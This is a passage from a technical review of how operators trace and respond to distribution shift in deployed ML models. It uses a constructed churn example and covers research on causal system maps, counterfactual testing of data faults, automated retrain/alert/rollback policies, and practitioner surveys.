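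| Stage | Learned by comparing features | Learned from other records |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing | Offers rose by 22% |
| Model | Average activity fell | Date and status of the last retraining |
| Outside causes | Ages unchanged, activity down in every group | Causal graph, holiday calendar, list of possible events |
| Data pipeline | Nothing | Source of the feature, release message, share of empty fields |

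The feature comparison identified the right input and made two outside causes less likely. It couldn't distinguish users who had become less active from users whose sessions had gone missing, because both lower the same average. Records of data flow and messages about upstream changes showed which had happened, but only three of the 94 studies use such records and only four use such messages.

The finding that activity fell in every group may also have been misleading. If the empty fields all came from users on the new release, those users would have lost most of their recorded activity, while other users would have lost none. Splitting users by release would have shown this, but only if the company had stored the release with each session.

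The team's final check is weak because it reruns the calculation on a copy of the data from before the release. Activity, risk scores and offers return to normal, but they would do so whatever caused the drop. A better check would recompute this week's activity from the new session-length field. If activity were still low, users really would have become less active.

### Attribution over a map of the system

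*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2025) proposes automating much of this search with a map, a causal graph that covers the company's software and its customers. The map includes the output of each processing step, the conditions that affect a step (such as the model version or the age of the data), and real-world quantities that the company can observe only through its records.

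After an alert, a program calculates how much each mechanism contributed to the shift, for example with the Shapley method that Budhathoki and colleagues applied to census data. It does this in up to three stages:

1. Find out whether the shift arose in the data pipeline, the model or the application that acts on the predictions. This determines which team should investigate.
2. Open a detailed graph of that part and look for the step or condition that changed.
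3. If the shift was already present where data enter the pipeline, check whether a known outside cause, such as worse service, explains it.

The cause can remain ambiguous at every stage of the tracing. If most of the shift traces to the activity feature, either the pipeline or the customers may have changed. If it traces to the pipeline's first activity counts, both explanations are still possible. If it then traces to activity itself and not to any known cause of activity, the procedure ends without a diagnosis.

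The constructed churn case would probably end that way. The session lengths go missing before the pipeline's first count, and no known outside cause has changed. The program could identify the fault only if someone had already added the share of empty session lengths to the map. Leest and colleagues have not tested the proposal. It also requires tracing individual records through every processing step, which they call an open problem.

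### Testing a fault on old data

An operator can know the cause without knowing how much harm it did. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues (October 2026), estimates the harm by recreating the fault in older data with known outcomes. It separates the true features X from the recorded features X*. The population can change, which alters P(X, Y), or the processing can change, which alters P(X* | X).

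Suppose 5% of active users and 60% of inactive users leave, and a model predicts that everyone recorded as inactive will leave. When the system fails to match a user with their activity data (a failed join), it records the user as inactive. The recorded data look the same in the last three rows of the table.

| What happened | Truly inactive | Recorded as inactive | Accuracy now | Accuracy after repair |
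|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 20% | 20% | 88% | – |
| Users became less active | 60% | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| Join failed for half of users | 20% | 60% | 52% | 88% |
| Some of both: join failed for a third | 40% | 60% | 63% | 81% |

Reweighting the reference data to match the recorded activity would give 74% in all three cases. The new method instead works as follows, using the last row:

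1. Read from the pipeline's logs that a third of joins failed.
2. Look only at users whose join succeeded, of whom 40% are inactive, and reweight the reference data to match.
3. Mark a random third of the reference users as inactive, as the fault does.
4. Run the model and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives 63%.
5. Repeat without the fault. This gives 81%, so the repair is worth 18 points.

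Without the reweighting, the repair would appear to be worth 24 points, because the older data contain more active users whom the fault can affect. The method assumes that users with the same true activity are as likely to leave as before, so it can't detect an outcome shift.

Leest and colleagues tested it on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about music-service churn, trip durations and loan defaults. They introduced missing values, outdated values and changed calculations, so they knew the true effect of each fault. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in estimating accuracy on data with missing values.

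| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only, using all recorded features | Recreate the fault only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmarks | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Churn | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1. The benefit of a repair was easier to estimate. On the churn data with missing values, the error in the estimated accuracy gain was 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 without the reweighting and 2.4 when assuming no gain.

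They also followed a churn model for 12 weeks while introducing five faults. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. The method correctly identified that fixing a table of payment types would help most. In week 9, it correctly ranked fixing a currency error first. Without the reweighting, that repair looked slightly harmful. The method missed a sharp loss of performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled for unknown reasons.

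This is good evidence that the size of a data fault is a poor guide to what to repair first. It doesn't show that the method can find faults, because in the main experiments the researchers specified which faults were present. When there were four faults at once, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real incident.

### Which response fits which diagnosis

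Each diagnosis calls for a different response, and an operator can usually do a quick check before acting on it.

| Diagnosis | Response | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recording or processing | Repair the pipeline and recompute the affected predictions | Whether the same records look normal once corrected |
| The outcome became more or less common, but cases with each outcome look the same | Recalibrate | The new rate, in a small random sample with known outcomes |
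| The relation between inputs and outcomes changed | Retrain | Whether there are enough outcomes from after the change |
| The model got worse for one subgroup | Restrict its use there until an update works | Accuracy on new cases from the whole subgroup |
| A new model version does worse than the old one | Roll back | Both versions on the same recent cases |
| The shift is harmless or temporary | Do nothing, but keep monitoring | Whether predictions or accuracy changed enough to matter |

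In the constructed churn case, only the first response works. Recalibrating would treat the missing sessions as a real rise in churn. Retraining on the faulty records could teach the model that users who look inactive often stay, a pattern that would no longer hold after the repair. Rolling back the model wouldn't help because the old version would receive the same faulty inputs. Rolling back the logging software would help.

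Restoring the old process isn't always possible or helpful. The hospital that extracted emergency visits differently could correct its records, but Clalit can't undo a permanent change of blood-test kit and would need to convert the values or update the model. In week 12 of the churn test, replacing outdated activity values with current ones lowered the model's F1.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

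*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a program, RAR, that automatically chooses among three of these responses. RAR retrains a model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the outcomes for the planned training data have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

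A retrained model handles 20% of cases at first and then all of them, while the old model stays available. The program rolls back to the old model if the new one performs clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted.

To compare policies, they use the score

correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the number of prediction errors that count as much as one retraining. If ρ is 100, an alert counts as much as 5 errors and a rollback as much as 20. A retraining that raises accuracy by two percentage points then prevents 100 errors over 5,000 predictions, which is enough to offset the retraining.

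The evaluation of the policies covered eight real data streams and five partly artificial ones. With ρ at 1, retraining on a schedule or after every alarm scored best or tied for best on every stream. At higher costs, RAR beat both of those policies and doing nothing on four streams, but only within a certain range of ρ, such as 41 to 1,013 on one stream. Only one of the four was an unaltered real stream.

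The evidence for rollback was weak. Sadeghian and colleagues built one stream of 539,383 cases with subtle data corruption, where they expected rollback to show its value. RAR did roll models back on this stream, but at ρ = 1 it scored about 25,800 lower than retraining after every alarm. Removing the trial period, and with it all rollbacks, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams at the same cost. However, before a real change had occurred, RAR retrained only between an eighth and a third as often as the policy that retrains after every alarm.

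RAR hardly uses localization. It checks each feature for signs of corruption, such as empty or frozen values, but doesn't look for a harmed subgroup or a cause. Sadeghian and colleagues leave conditions on subgroups to future work. Their results therefore can't show whether localization leads to better responses. In the constructed churn case, the check for empty values would miss the fault because the pipeline has already dropped the incomplete sessions. Because outcomes arrive a month late, RAR could at first only alert a person, who would still have to trace the cause.

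### What practitioners do after an alarm

In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 77% monitor their models and that retraining is a common response to drift or falling accuracy. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem takes from three days to more than a week. The survey doesn't show how often practitioners retrained a model when the fault was in the data.

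Leest and colleagues report in the system-maps survey that engineers often keep what they know about likely causes in chat threads or personal notes. This makes it hard for other teams to use. For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners and traced most of the problems they described to poor tools, organizational obstacles or gaps in knowledge.

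Alarm fatigue makes it harder to trace an alert and choose a response, and it led engineers at Meta to abandon a data check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* adds that when something does go wrong, teams may struggle to tell a failed data feed from a real change in the population, which is the distinction the churn team needed to make.

There is little evidence about which tools help. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found that investigating and responding to alerts still depend heavily on people. Of the 78 approaches and tools it reviewed, 45 had no formal evaluation, and only nine had been formally evaluated in live use.

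Practitioners may care less about explanations than researchers do. When Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners which improvements they wanted, explanations of problems and their causes received 7% of all choices, compared with 12% for recommended fixes and 19% for automatic setup of monitors.
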